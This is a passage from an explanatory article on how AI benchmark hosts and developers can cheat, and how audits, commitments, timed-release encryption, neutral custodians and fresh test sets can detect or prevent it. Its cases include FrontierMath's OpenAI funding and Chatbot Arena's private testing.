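| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99.5% |

A 10% sample will almost certainly include a bad item if the set contains fifty of them, but has only a one in ten chance if the set contains just one. The size of the set makes little difference, because the sample grows with it. An auditor who cares about the proportion of bad items can instead choose a fixed number of items to sample. If 1% of a very large set is bad, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including a bad item.

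A few missed items matter more in some contests than in others. Five bad questions out of 1,000 can shift a model's score by at most half a percentage point, which would only affect a close ranking. But in a capture-the-flag game with ten levels, one impossible level may decide who gets the prize.

These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every bad item they check, but they can easily miss a wrong answer to a hard chemistry question. If they recognise only half of the bad items they check, the chance of catching at least one of ten falls from 65% to about 40%.

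Even a small sample may deter cheating if the penalty is large. In a simple model by Karamuk and colleagues, a host gains G if one bad item escapes the audit and loses R if the audit catches it, which happens with probability p. A host that cares only about its average gain does at least as well by being honest if p ≥ G/(G+R). The penalty must therefore be at least nine times the gain with a 10% sample, and 19 times with a 5% sample. A company whose new product depends on a benchmark might gain so much from cheating that no realistic penalty is big enough.

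A larger sample makes rigging easier to detect but leaves fewer unseen questions for later tests, since developers can train on whatever the host publishes. If a host kept the same questions and published a random 10% of the full set every year, about 65% of them would be public after ten years.

### Drawing again until the sample looks good

Even with the beacon, a host can enter the draw several times and keep the best result, which cryptographers call grinding. The host can register five versions of the commitment, perhaps by changing the salts or the order of the items. Each version gets a different sample because its hash is part of the calculation in step 4. The host then publishes only the receipt for the best sample.

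If one sample catches a problem with probability P, a host who secretly tries g samples has a 1 − P^g chance of finding at least one that misses it. When ten of 1,000 items are bad, a single 10% sample misses them all with a probability of 35%, but five hidden attempts raise the host's chance of escape to 88% (1 − 0.653^5). With fifty bad items, five attempts raise it only from 0.45% to 2.2%. About 150 attempts would raise it to 50%, though, and a computer can prepare that many commitments in under a minute.

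NoCherry deals with this by giving each audit a name made up of the host's signing key, a title and a serial number. Before the draw, the auditor and the host agree on the name and on the servers that must all provide receipts. An honest server registers only one commitment under each name, so if at least one of the servers is honest, at most one commitment can collect all the receipts.

The host sees the selected sample as soon as the beacon issues the value, before the auditor has any receipt. If the host dislikes the sample, it could discard the commitment, claim that a server had failed, and ask to start again under a new name. The auditor can't automatically reject this excuse, because servers do sometimes reject a late file.

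After the draw, the auditor asks every server what it has registered under the agreed name. If any server holds a commitment that the host signed, the audit uses that commitment, and the host fails unless it produces all the receipts and selected items for it. The auditor allows a new name only if every server answers and none has anything under the old one. An honest host can therefore fail because one server was briefly unreachable. Using a later round than a+2 gives the file more time to arrive and makes such failures less likely.

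The rule works only if the host can't pose as somebody else. A host can create many signing keys, so it could try the draw with twenty of them and present the one with the most favorable result to an auditor who accepts any key. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use NoCherry in a benchmark where each institution joins by invitation under a single identity. A contest host could get similar protection by publishing its key and the name of the audit in the rules before play begins.

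### Opening a secret without the host's help

A host that dislikes the selected items can refuse to reveal them, just as it can refuse to open a commitment to a flag. Timed release makes the secret recoverable even then, which penalising the host would not do. The host publishes an encrypted file that anybody can open after a certain date without the host's help.

The drand project offers a tool for this called tlock, which it describes as the first widely available scheme of its kind. To encrypt a file, the host needs only the network's public key and the number of a future round. The key to the file is the signature that the operators will produce for that round, so nobody has the key until the operators sign the round and the signature becomes public.

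The company with the $10,000 chatbot contest could encrypt its prompt, flag and salts to a round 30 days away, which is 864,000 rounds ahead at three seconds a round. It would publish the encrypted file before play, alongside its ordinary commitments. If someone won in the first week, the company could open the commitments itself. If it went silent, contestants could decrypt the file on the thirtieth day and check the contents against the commitments. First Proof could have used the same method instead of relying on a promise to release the proofs. The organizers also could not have prepared two keys that opened one file to different answers, because everybody would decrypt it with the same signature.

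Nobody would discover that a host had encrypted gibberish until the release round, so the rules should treat an unreadable file as a loss for the host. The release date also can't be changed, so if the host pauses the game for a week to repair a filter, the flag still becomes public on the original date. Operators could open the file early if enough of them conspired to reach the threshold, and if the network shut down before the release date, the file would stay locked unless the host opened its commitments. A company that wants to keep its prompt confidential after the contest can't use timed release for the prompt.

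### What a sample cannot show

A random sample is evidence about the set of questions the host committed to, which may not be the set it used. A host could commit to 1,000 excellent questions, pass the audit, and score the models on 1,000 others. It could also leave its 200 worst questions out of the commitment and still use them. Both schemes would pass every check in NoCherry. Karamuk and colleagues compare this with election audits, where one procedure samples the ballots and another establishes that none are missing.

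A sample can reveal one kind of padding, in which the host commits to questions it has not yet written. When the beacon selects one of these empty entries, the host cannot produce a question that matches the commitment. The chance of catching a single empty entry equals the sampling rate.

A random sample also cannot show how the host chose the questions. Wohnig and colleagues criticize Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, because its organizers kept only questions that five particular models had failed. This puts those five models at a disadvantage against any newcomer, even one that is no better. A reviewer could examine a random sample of the questions, find each one clear and correctly answered, and see no sign of the bias.

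The host can partly solve this problem by publishing, with each score, the salted hashes of the questions the model received. Contestants can then confirm that those hashes are all on the committed list and that none is missing. The host could still list one set of questions and send another, unless an enclave runs the test and refuses any question that is not on the list. Using an enclave would establish which questions the model answered, but contestants would still have to rely on somebody who saw the whole collection to tell them which questions the host discarded before making the commitment.

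## Outside custody of test questions and answers

A host can also cheat by giving the answers to one contestant, without discarding or altering any questions. Its commitments still open correctly, a random sample still turns up sound questions, and an enclave still confirms that the model answered the committed ones, because none of these checks shows who has read the questions.

A sponsor with a copy of the answers could also gain an unfair advantage, even without training a model on them. It could score fifty trial versions of a model and release the best one, or find out which kinds of question its model gets wrong and buy more training data of those kinds. The surest protection is to keep the questions and answers away from anybody with a stake in the result. FrontierMath's sponsor owned the questions and had most of the answers.

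### How OpenAI came to hold the FrontierMath answers

Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and no model at the time could solve more than 2% of them. The problems were new and unpublished, so a high score seemed difficult to fake.

OpenAI paid for most of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several potential funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned them and could see the questions and solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal the sponsorship. Epoch asked for this before it announced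 the benchmark in November, but didn't get a usable answer until just before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December.

That day OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch disclosed the connection in a new version of its paper, where a footnote thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not yet say that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the answers.

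Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 a contractor complained about this on the forum LessWrong, and Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians. Epoch later clarified that the contract had never stopped it from telling them that an AI company was paying, so OpenAI's terms only partly explain why they heard late.

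Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems. The agreement was verbal, which would make it hard to enforce, and it did not clearly rule out using the problems to compare trial versions of a model.

He mentioned a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen, which would let Epoch check OpenAI's scores. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing this set. Glazer believed the o3 score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. In a clarification published later that month, Epoch said it was still finalising 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

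### The case against OpenAI

Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, quotes Gary Marcus, a sceptic of AI companies' claims, who wanted OpenAI to reveal how much it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about whether it used its access in training o3. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. This denial goes further than the verbal agreement, but outsiders cannot verify it.

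In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected to the plan for the held-out set. He argued that if mathematicians can solve the problems for Epoch, OpenAI can pay other mathematicians to solve them too. Job advertisements for the project offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, so at similar rates OpenAI could have bought solutions to all 50 for $50,000 or less. Other companies could not have done this, because Epoch could not show them the questions.

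Glazer thought that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its score. Romer replied that a company racing to dominate a market can profit from a lie that lasts only until the company is ahead. His argument about motive is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI lied. Romer also wrongly predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently.

### What later tests found

Epoch published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025. The model solved about 10% of the problems, a lower score than OpenAI had originally stated (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

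Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold (the software that lets a model run tools and check its work) or given the model more computing time per question. It also used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The lower score is a good reason to distrust a company's own figures, but it does not suggest that o3 had memorised the answers. Memorised answers should have helped o3 in Epoch's test too, unless the released version differed greatly from the one OpenAI tested in December.

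A better test for leaks compares a model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its scores on the rest. Epoch AI has published this comparison for newer models in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 contain the original problems, and Tier 4 is a later set of research-level problems that OpenAI also paid for.

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solution | Solved, where it did not |
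|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models scored higher on the problems that OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. But with only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, a difference has to reach about 15 points to be significant, so this test would usually miss a real advantage of 5 or 10 points. The comparison would also mislead if one group of problems were harder, and it concerns models released long after o3.

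The case therefore established a serious conflict of interest that OpenAI and Epoch did not disclose until the day OpenAI benefited from it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers or used them in any other way to raise its score.

Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part. It also improved the terms for the later problems. In early 2026 OpenAI had all 290 private questions in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237. In Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, while Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions for the other 20. Withholding the questions too largely meets Romer's objection, because OpenAI could not commission solutions to questions it didn't have.

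### Errors in the hidden answers

Keeping FrontierMath private also made its mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

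After human checks, the figure was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch released a second version on 12 June, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12. It has 338 problems, 12 of them public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the scores rose but the ranking of models barely changed, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solving 87% of Tiers 1–3 and 88% of Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported 98% on Tier 4, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best models.

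A wrong answer in a hidden key can help expose a leak, because a model that has memorised the key will repeat the error, while a model that works through the problem is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer. So a model that had memorised the first version should have lost points on the problems where Epoch corrected the answer. Scores generally rose, but this is only weak evidence against widespread memorisation, because gains on other problems could have hidden such losses.

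### Four custody arrangements

Under every arrangement, some people hold the questions and could leak them. The third row of this table describes the ARC Prize, a contest with abstract puzzles.

| Arrangement | Who can still leak | Who pays the custodian |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator holds everything | Its staff, the question writers, and any company whose servers receive the questions during a test | Donors, a sponsor, or the company under test |
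| The sponsor sees questions but not answers | All of these, plus the sponsor, which can have the questions solved | The sponsor |
| A platform has a semi-private set for commercial models and a private set for contest entries | The platform's staff and trusted partners and, for the semi-private set, the model companies | Donors, including AI companies |
| A neutral body holds the prompts | Its staff and whoever runs the test | Member companies, test fees or public money |

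Testing a commercial model over the internet means sending the questions to its developer. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have exposed test data to OpenAI's models this way, about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. If a model's weights are public, an evaluator can avoid this by running the model on another company's servers, as Epoch did with DeepSeek-V3.2 for data security. With a closed model, the evaluator has to either run the test in an enclave, as Google DeepMind and its partners did in their 2026 pilot, or rely on the developer's promise not to keep the questions.

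The evaluator also needs money. xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model and supplied free computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published the result, an unflattering 2% on Tier 4. Still, an evaluator that hopes for repeat business has a reason to score its customers generously.

### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests. In the first two versions, the model sees examples of a puzzle and must work out the answer and give it as a grid. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

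The foundation uses the semi-private puzzles to test commercial models. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* currently requires every model provider to agree to keep no data from the test. The foundation concedes that some leakage may happen anyway, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because the puzzles would have been subject to a data-retention requirement. This left one of the leading models without a verified score.

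Access to the private set is much more restricted. The foundation uses it to score contest entries. Under the rules in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2025), it scored entries on this set once, after the contest closed. Teams had to publish their solutions before they received their official scores, so others could look for signs that an entry had the answers built in.

To detect leaks, the foundation compares scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. Developers can train on the public puzzles, so the foundation treats a shrinking gap between the two scores as a warning that the semi-private set has become exposed. The warning is hard to interpret because the gap also shrinks when a model solves nearly everything in both sets. In ARC-AGI-3, the public puzzles are harder, so a leak would widen the gap instead.

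Under a related rule, a new score from an outside submission to ARC-AGI-2 is accepted only if its public and semi-private results are within 3 percentage points of each other. If a system can solve half of all such puzzles, its score on a set of 120 will differ from 50% by more than 3 points about half the time by chance alone, so honest entries could easily fail.

The foundation takes donations from AI companies. It publishes its donors' names, gives them no access to the hidden puzzles, and does not delay results at their request. Staff and board members must declare past and pending jobs at the companies whose models they test, and anyone with such an interest takes no part in decisions about that company. The declarations close the gap that Bak-Coleman found in the AI Evaluator Forum's rules. Three academics review the testing policy but not every result. These rules reduce the motive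 to leak, but contestants must still trust the few people with access.

### A neutral custodian

A body that neither competes in nor sponsors the contest could hold the test questions and answers instead. MLCommons, the industry group whose prompts the evaluators used in the Google DeepMind pilot, nearly fits that description.

Companies that build AI systems pay to belong to MLCommons, so it is not independent of the industry. But no single company pays for everything, whereas OpenAI paid for all 300 of FrontierMath's problems, and rival members have a reason to object if one of them gets early access to a test. Wohnig and colleagues suggest MLCommons or NIST, the US standards agency, as a host for secret tests, with modest submission fees and public money to help academics take part. A fee that does not depend on the score would give the host less reason to favour anyone.

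Even after a neutral body takes custody of the questions, the people who wrote them still know them. A contract can require writers to keep their questions confidential, and the custodian can limit the damage from a leak by using many writers, so that each knows only a small part of the test.

### Auditing a benchmark that stays private

Test questions can be bad even if a custodian keeps them secure. In 2024, *TRUCE*, a paper from Microsoft Research India, proposed ways for an auditor to check a private benchmark, including when its owner may be dishonest.

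In the basic method, the auditor checks a random sample of the questions, as in NoCherry, but draws the sample itself instead of using a beacon. If 95% of the questions are good, the chance that 100 randomly chosen questions are all good is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. So if all 100 pass, the auditor can be fairly confident that more than 95% of the benchmark is sound.

An owner who may be dishonest must first commit to every question. Rajore and colleagues would give model developers and the auditor the same commitment. The owner would then use a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave to prove that the test used the committed questions. These steps are meant to stop the owner from showing the auditor one set of questions and testing models on another.

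A much smaller audit would have shown that FrontierMath had errors. Since 42% of the problems had faults, the chance that ten chosen at random were all sound is 0.58^10, or about 0.4%. Even if reviewers noticed only half the faults, they would have found at least one about 90% of the time. Finding qualified reviewers would have been the hard part, since a typical problem takes an expert several hours to solve.

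Rajore and colleagues also describe an audit that reveals no questions. If the auditor can write the check as a program, an enclave can run it on the hidden questions and release only the result. In 2024 no program could judge research-level mathematics well, but Epoch's 2026 review suggests that an AI reviewer could now do much of this judging. An enclave could then publish only the number of problems the reviewer flagged.

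The alternative to an enclave is secure multi-party computation, in which two computers calculate a result together by exchanging scrambled messages, and neither learns the other's data. This removes the need to trust a chip maker but is far slower. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, each test item took 0.053 seconds on an ordinary server, 0.054 seconds in confidential hardware and 12.3 seconds with this method. Testing 5,153 items also required the two computers to exchange about 199 terabytes. The software assumed that both sides followed the procedure, but there are slower versions that don't need this assumption.

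### PeerBench and questions that expire

A leaked question does less harm if the host soon stops using it. In October 2025 Wohnig and colleagues proposed PeerBench, a platform on which many people contribute questions and each test has a short life. A test goes through these steps:

1. A contributor writes a private test with a program to score it, and commits to both.
2. Every registered model answers the test once.
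3. At least three randomly assigned reviewers look at small portions of the test, as images that they can't copy, and rate its quality from −1 to 2.
4. The platform calculates how much the test counts towards each model's score.
5. When new tests arrive, the platform retires old ones, starting with those that have no weight, and publishes them with the models' answers, the scores and the reviews.

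The weight of a test depends on its average rating q and its author's reputation ρ:

w = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100))

The maximum weight of a test is 2. A test with a rating of −0.5 from an author with a reputation of 200 or more still gets a weight of 0.25, so a trusted author's bad questions can affect the ranking. Wohnig and colleagues say the formula is only an example and open to change.

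Contributors and reviewers would also put down a deposit and lose it for misconduct. The deposit is meant to deter contributors from passing their questions to a favoured developer, which the commitment cannot prevent. To detect leaks, the platform would look for a model that does much better on one contributor's tests than on everyone else's. This check might catch a contributor who leaks everything, but a model can also do unusually well on one person's tests because it is good at that person's subject.

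Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings correlate with the consensus, and they can see each other's reviews of the same test. This rewards agreement, so a reviewer who correctly identifies a subtle mistake that most others missed could lose reputation. FrontierMath's errors were of a kind that many experts had overlooked.

PeerBench's prototype also gives up some fairness for speed. The fairest method is to write the questions before a model appears, test all models on them at the same time, and never reuse them. But developers would have to wait for the next round, and contributors would have to keep writing good questions. The prototype instead tests new models immediately, and Wohnig and colleagues accept that a developer's later models may benefit from questions used to test its earlier ones. They propose a separate part of the platform for simultaneous tests.

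### Tests created after entries close

In the K Prize, a contest for AI systems that program, contestants submit their systems before the host collects the questions, so nobody can leak the answers to contestants beforehand. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, announced in March 2025 that the first round had closed with 616 teams and that he would begin collecting the test set. The questions were real faults and requests that people had reported in software projects on GitHub.

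The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the test questions and received $50,000, according to *New AI coding challenge just released their first results*. Konwinski also promised $1 million to the first open-source system to solve more than 90%.

The K Prize is similar in form to SWE-bench, whose questions are fixed and public. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives contamination as one reason for dropping that version of the benchmark. Contamination is only one possible reason that SWE-bench scores are so much higher than the K Prize's 7.5%. K Prize entries also run offline with limited computing power, which excludes the largest models, and the fresh questions may have been harder. In *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*, the researcher Sayash Kapoor argues for building new tests for existing benchmarks, since without them nobody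 can tell contamination from other explanations.

Writing the test after entries are submitted prevents answers from leaking beforehand but gives the host a new way to cheat. The host can privately run the entries on many candidate questions and keep those that suit its favourite. There is no evidence that this happened in the K Prize. A host can rule it out by publishing the selection rule before the deadline, for example that the test will include every fault that the developers of 50 named projects fix in May. If there are too many, the host can choose among them by public random draw. The rule should exclude faults that contestants reported or fixed, because otherwise a team could plant easy ones.

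Forecasting questions work in a similar way. Contestants might estimate the probability that a country's unemployment rate will rise next month, and the host scores them when the figure comes out. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and the lowest average wins. The host doesn't know the answers when entries close, but other people may. An official who has seen the figures early could tip off a contestant, so questions whose answers somebody already knows are a poor choice.

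Using fresh questions in each round makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. A rise from 7.5% to 12% could mean that the systems improved or that the new questions were easier. Chance also affects scores, since a system that can solve half of all such questions will vary by about 5 points either way on a test of 100 questions. Forecasting has the same problem, because some months are much more predictable than others.

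The host can reduce this problem by rerunning old entries on each new set of questions. If last year's winner solves 7.5% of the old set and 11% of the new one, the new set is probably easier, and a newcomer's 12% is less impressive than it looks. This works when the host has the complete system, as it does with open-source entries. It often fails with commercial models because their developers change or withdraw them. Forecasting systems are even harder to rerun fairly, because an old model's training data is more out of date than it was when the model was new.

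Unsolved mathematics problems avoid the wait for new questions, and they have no answer key for a sponsor to obtain. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, but whose proposed solutions a computer can check. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems have to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, writing the argument in a formal language so that a computer can verify it.

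These tests also make it hard to compare systems, but for a different reason. Once a solution is published, later systems can look it up, so the problem is no longer a fair test. A failure is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether the problem was within reach. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems in Epoch's open collection.

It is also difficult to be sure that nobody has the answer. When GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve a problem in FrontierMath's Tier 4, it appeared to have found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the paper.

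## Private trials and selective publication of scores

A contest that ranks AI systems by people's preferences can mislead even though it has no answer key to leak and every published score is true. This happens when some contestants test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a chatbot, whose scores differ only by luck, and publishes the highest score. If a rival enters one chatbot of the same quality, the company will rank higher 27 times in 28, because the rival wins only if its score is the highest of all 28.

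The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Its operator called itself LMArena in 2025 and is now a company called Arena.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

A visitor to the site types a request and sees answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. The site calls each comparison a battle. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if the models were still anonymous.

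The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method similar to the Elo system in chess. It assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the gap between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead should win 53%. The software looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It can compare two models that were never paired by using their results against shared opponents.

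Developers can also enter unreleased models under codenames. Arena collects votes on such a model, gives the developer the results privately and takes the model off the site. The developer can then release that version, a different one or none. LMArena's *two year celebration* reports more than 300 of these private tests, compared with just over 400 public models.

### The trials before Llama 4

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues released *The Leaderboard Illusion*, later presented at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The paper compiles records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

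To find the private tests, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify their developers. If a model's answers consistently named the same company, they attributed the model to that company. They counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from academic labs. Models sometimes misidentify their developers, so a few attributions may be wrong. The search took place just before Meta launched its Llama 4 models, which partly explains why Meta had the most private models.

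Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its models on the leaderboard and competes with the companies they criticized. They disclosed this and wrote that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few battles.

The researchers could not see the scores of other companies' private models, so they don't know whether Meta released its top scorer or how much it gained from the choice. Instead they experimented with Cohere's models. They entered two identical copies of a small model without telling LMArena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

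### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a version of its Maverick model ranked second on Chatbot Arena. That version, listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

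LMArena published more than 2,000 of Llama 4 Maverick's battles and added the downloadable version of the model to the site. That version ranked below older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Wiggers, *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*).

According to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that the ranked model was a "chat optimized version". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. The score was genuine, but it came from a model the public could not get, and readers had no notice that it did not apply to the free model. LMArena shares the blame because it put the score on the leaderboard.

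Meta was also rumoured to have trained Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then its head of generative AI, called this "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. The Maverick mismatch is not evidence either way, because a company can tune a model to please voters without seeing any test answers.

### How much luck can add

A rating's standard error measures how far luck typically moves it. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents and has no ties, the standard error after n votes is about 347/√n points, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000. The error ranges for Cohere's two identical copies also imply a standard error of about 11 points each, so luck alone could easily produce a 17-point gap between them.

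Suppose a developer tests N equally good versions whose errors are independent. On average, the best score exceeds the true rating by the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. For N = 27, this maximum is about 2.0. As a rough check, one draw has a 97.5% chance of falling below 1.96, so the chance that all 27 do is 0.975^27, or about 50%.

| Versions tested | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
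|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

An extra 22 points corresponds to winning 53% of battles instead of 50%, a difference few users would notice. It can still move a model up several places, since four other models ranked between Cohere's two identical copies, which scored 17 points apart.

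In practice, the errors are not fully independent, because the versions face many of the same opponents. If the site has rated those opponents too low, it will rate every version too low, and this shared error gives the developer no advantage from picking the version with the highest score. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1−ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce an excess of 22 points to about 16.

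Retesting the chosen version with new votes removes the excess on average, because the errors in those votes played no part in the choice. If the host keeps the old votes, some of the excess remains. For example, adding 2,000 new votes to the 1,000 old ones leaves a third of it, or about 7 points.

A developer's versions usually differ in quality as well as luck. If their true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 would score about 46 points above the average version after 1,000 votes each. In a retest, that lead would shrink to 35 points on average. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena, argues that the part of the lead that remains is no problem, since one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

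That is a fair argument if the voters' favourite is also the most useful model. But Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well there. A developer can pick the version that does these things best, and a retest by the same voters will confirm the choice. Maverick ranked second in one version and below models from the previous year in another. Luck of about 20 points seems too small to explain that gap, so the customization was probably the main cause.

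### Unequal shares of battles and data

Private tests also give companies data. A company that serves its models to the site from its own computers receives every request visitors send to those models, including codenamed ones. Cohere's share of requests rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. The busiest OpenAI and Google models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the busiest model from the start-up Reka. The paper also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. These 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and nearly 90% of the open ones.

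Showing one model more often doesn't raise its rating directly, though it makes the rating more precise. Retiring models can distort the ranking if visitors' requests change over time, because a retired model keeps a rating based on the old requests. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four.

The larger concern is that developers can train on data from Chatbot Arena. Of the requests that Cohere's models received there in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data that came from the site. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena.

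With no Arena data in its training, the model won 23.5% of the comparisons. It won 42.7% with 30% Arena data and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. So the training made the model better at the kind of request Arena's visitors send, but not more knowledgeable. The experiment does not show that OpenAI or Google trained on their Arena data in this way.

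### LMArena's reply

LMArena disputed much of this. It first responded on social media that it published a score only for the model a company released, and that this stopped companies from reporting the highest score from their tests. Willison found this response disappointing, because a company can get the same benefit by releasing whichever version scored highest.

A longer answer followed in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. On the main points it says:

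- **Access to private tests.** Any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMArena had helped Cohere to test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised to state explicitly in future that everyone may test several versions, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.
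- **The gain from testing many versions.** The first edition of the paper claimed 100 points, from a simulation that simply drew random numbers with a spread the researchers had picked. LMArena's own simulation of 50 identical versions, with 3,000 votes, gave about 11 points. This is close to the 14 in the table above. The researchers have since replaced their simulation with one that uses Bradley-Terry ratings and shows a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, though a summary in the same paper still mentions 100 points for 10.
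- **Identical models with different scores.** The error ranges of the two copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer that picks the higher score is profiting from exactly that noise.
- **The share of open models.** The paper's figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, and the true share was 40.9%. The revised paper counts these models separately, and its two figures add up to 38.6%, so the sides now nearly agree.
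- **Unequal sampling.** The site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer it.
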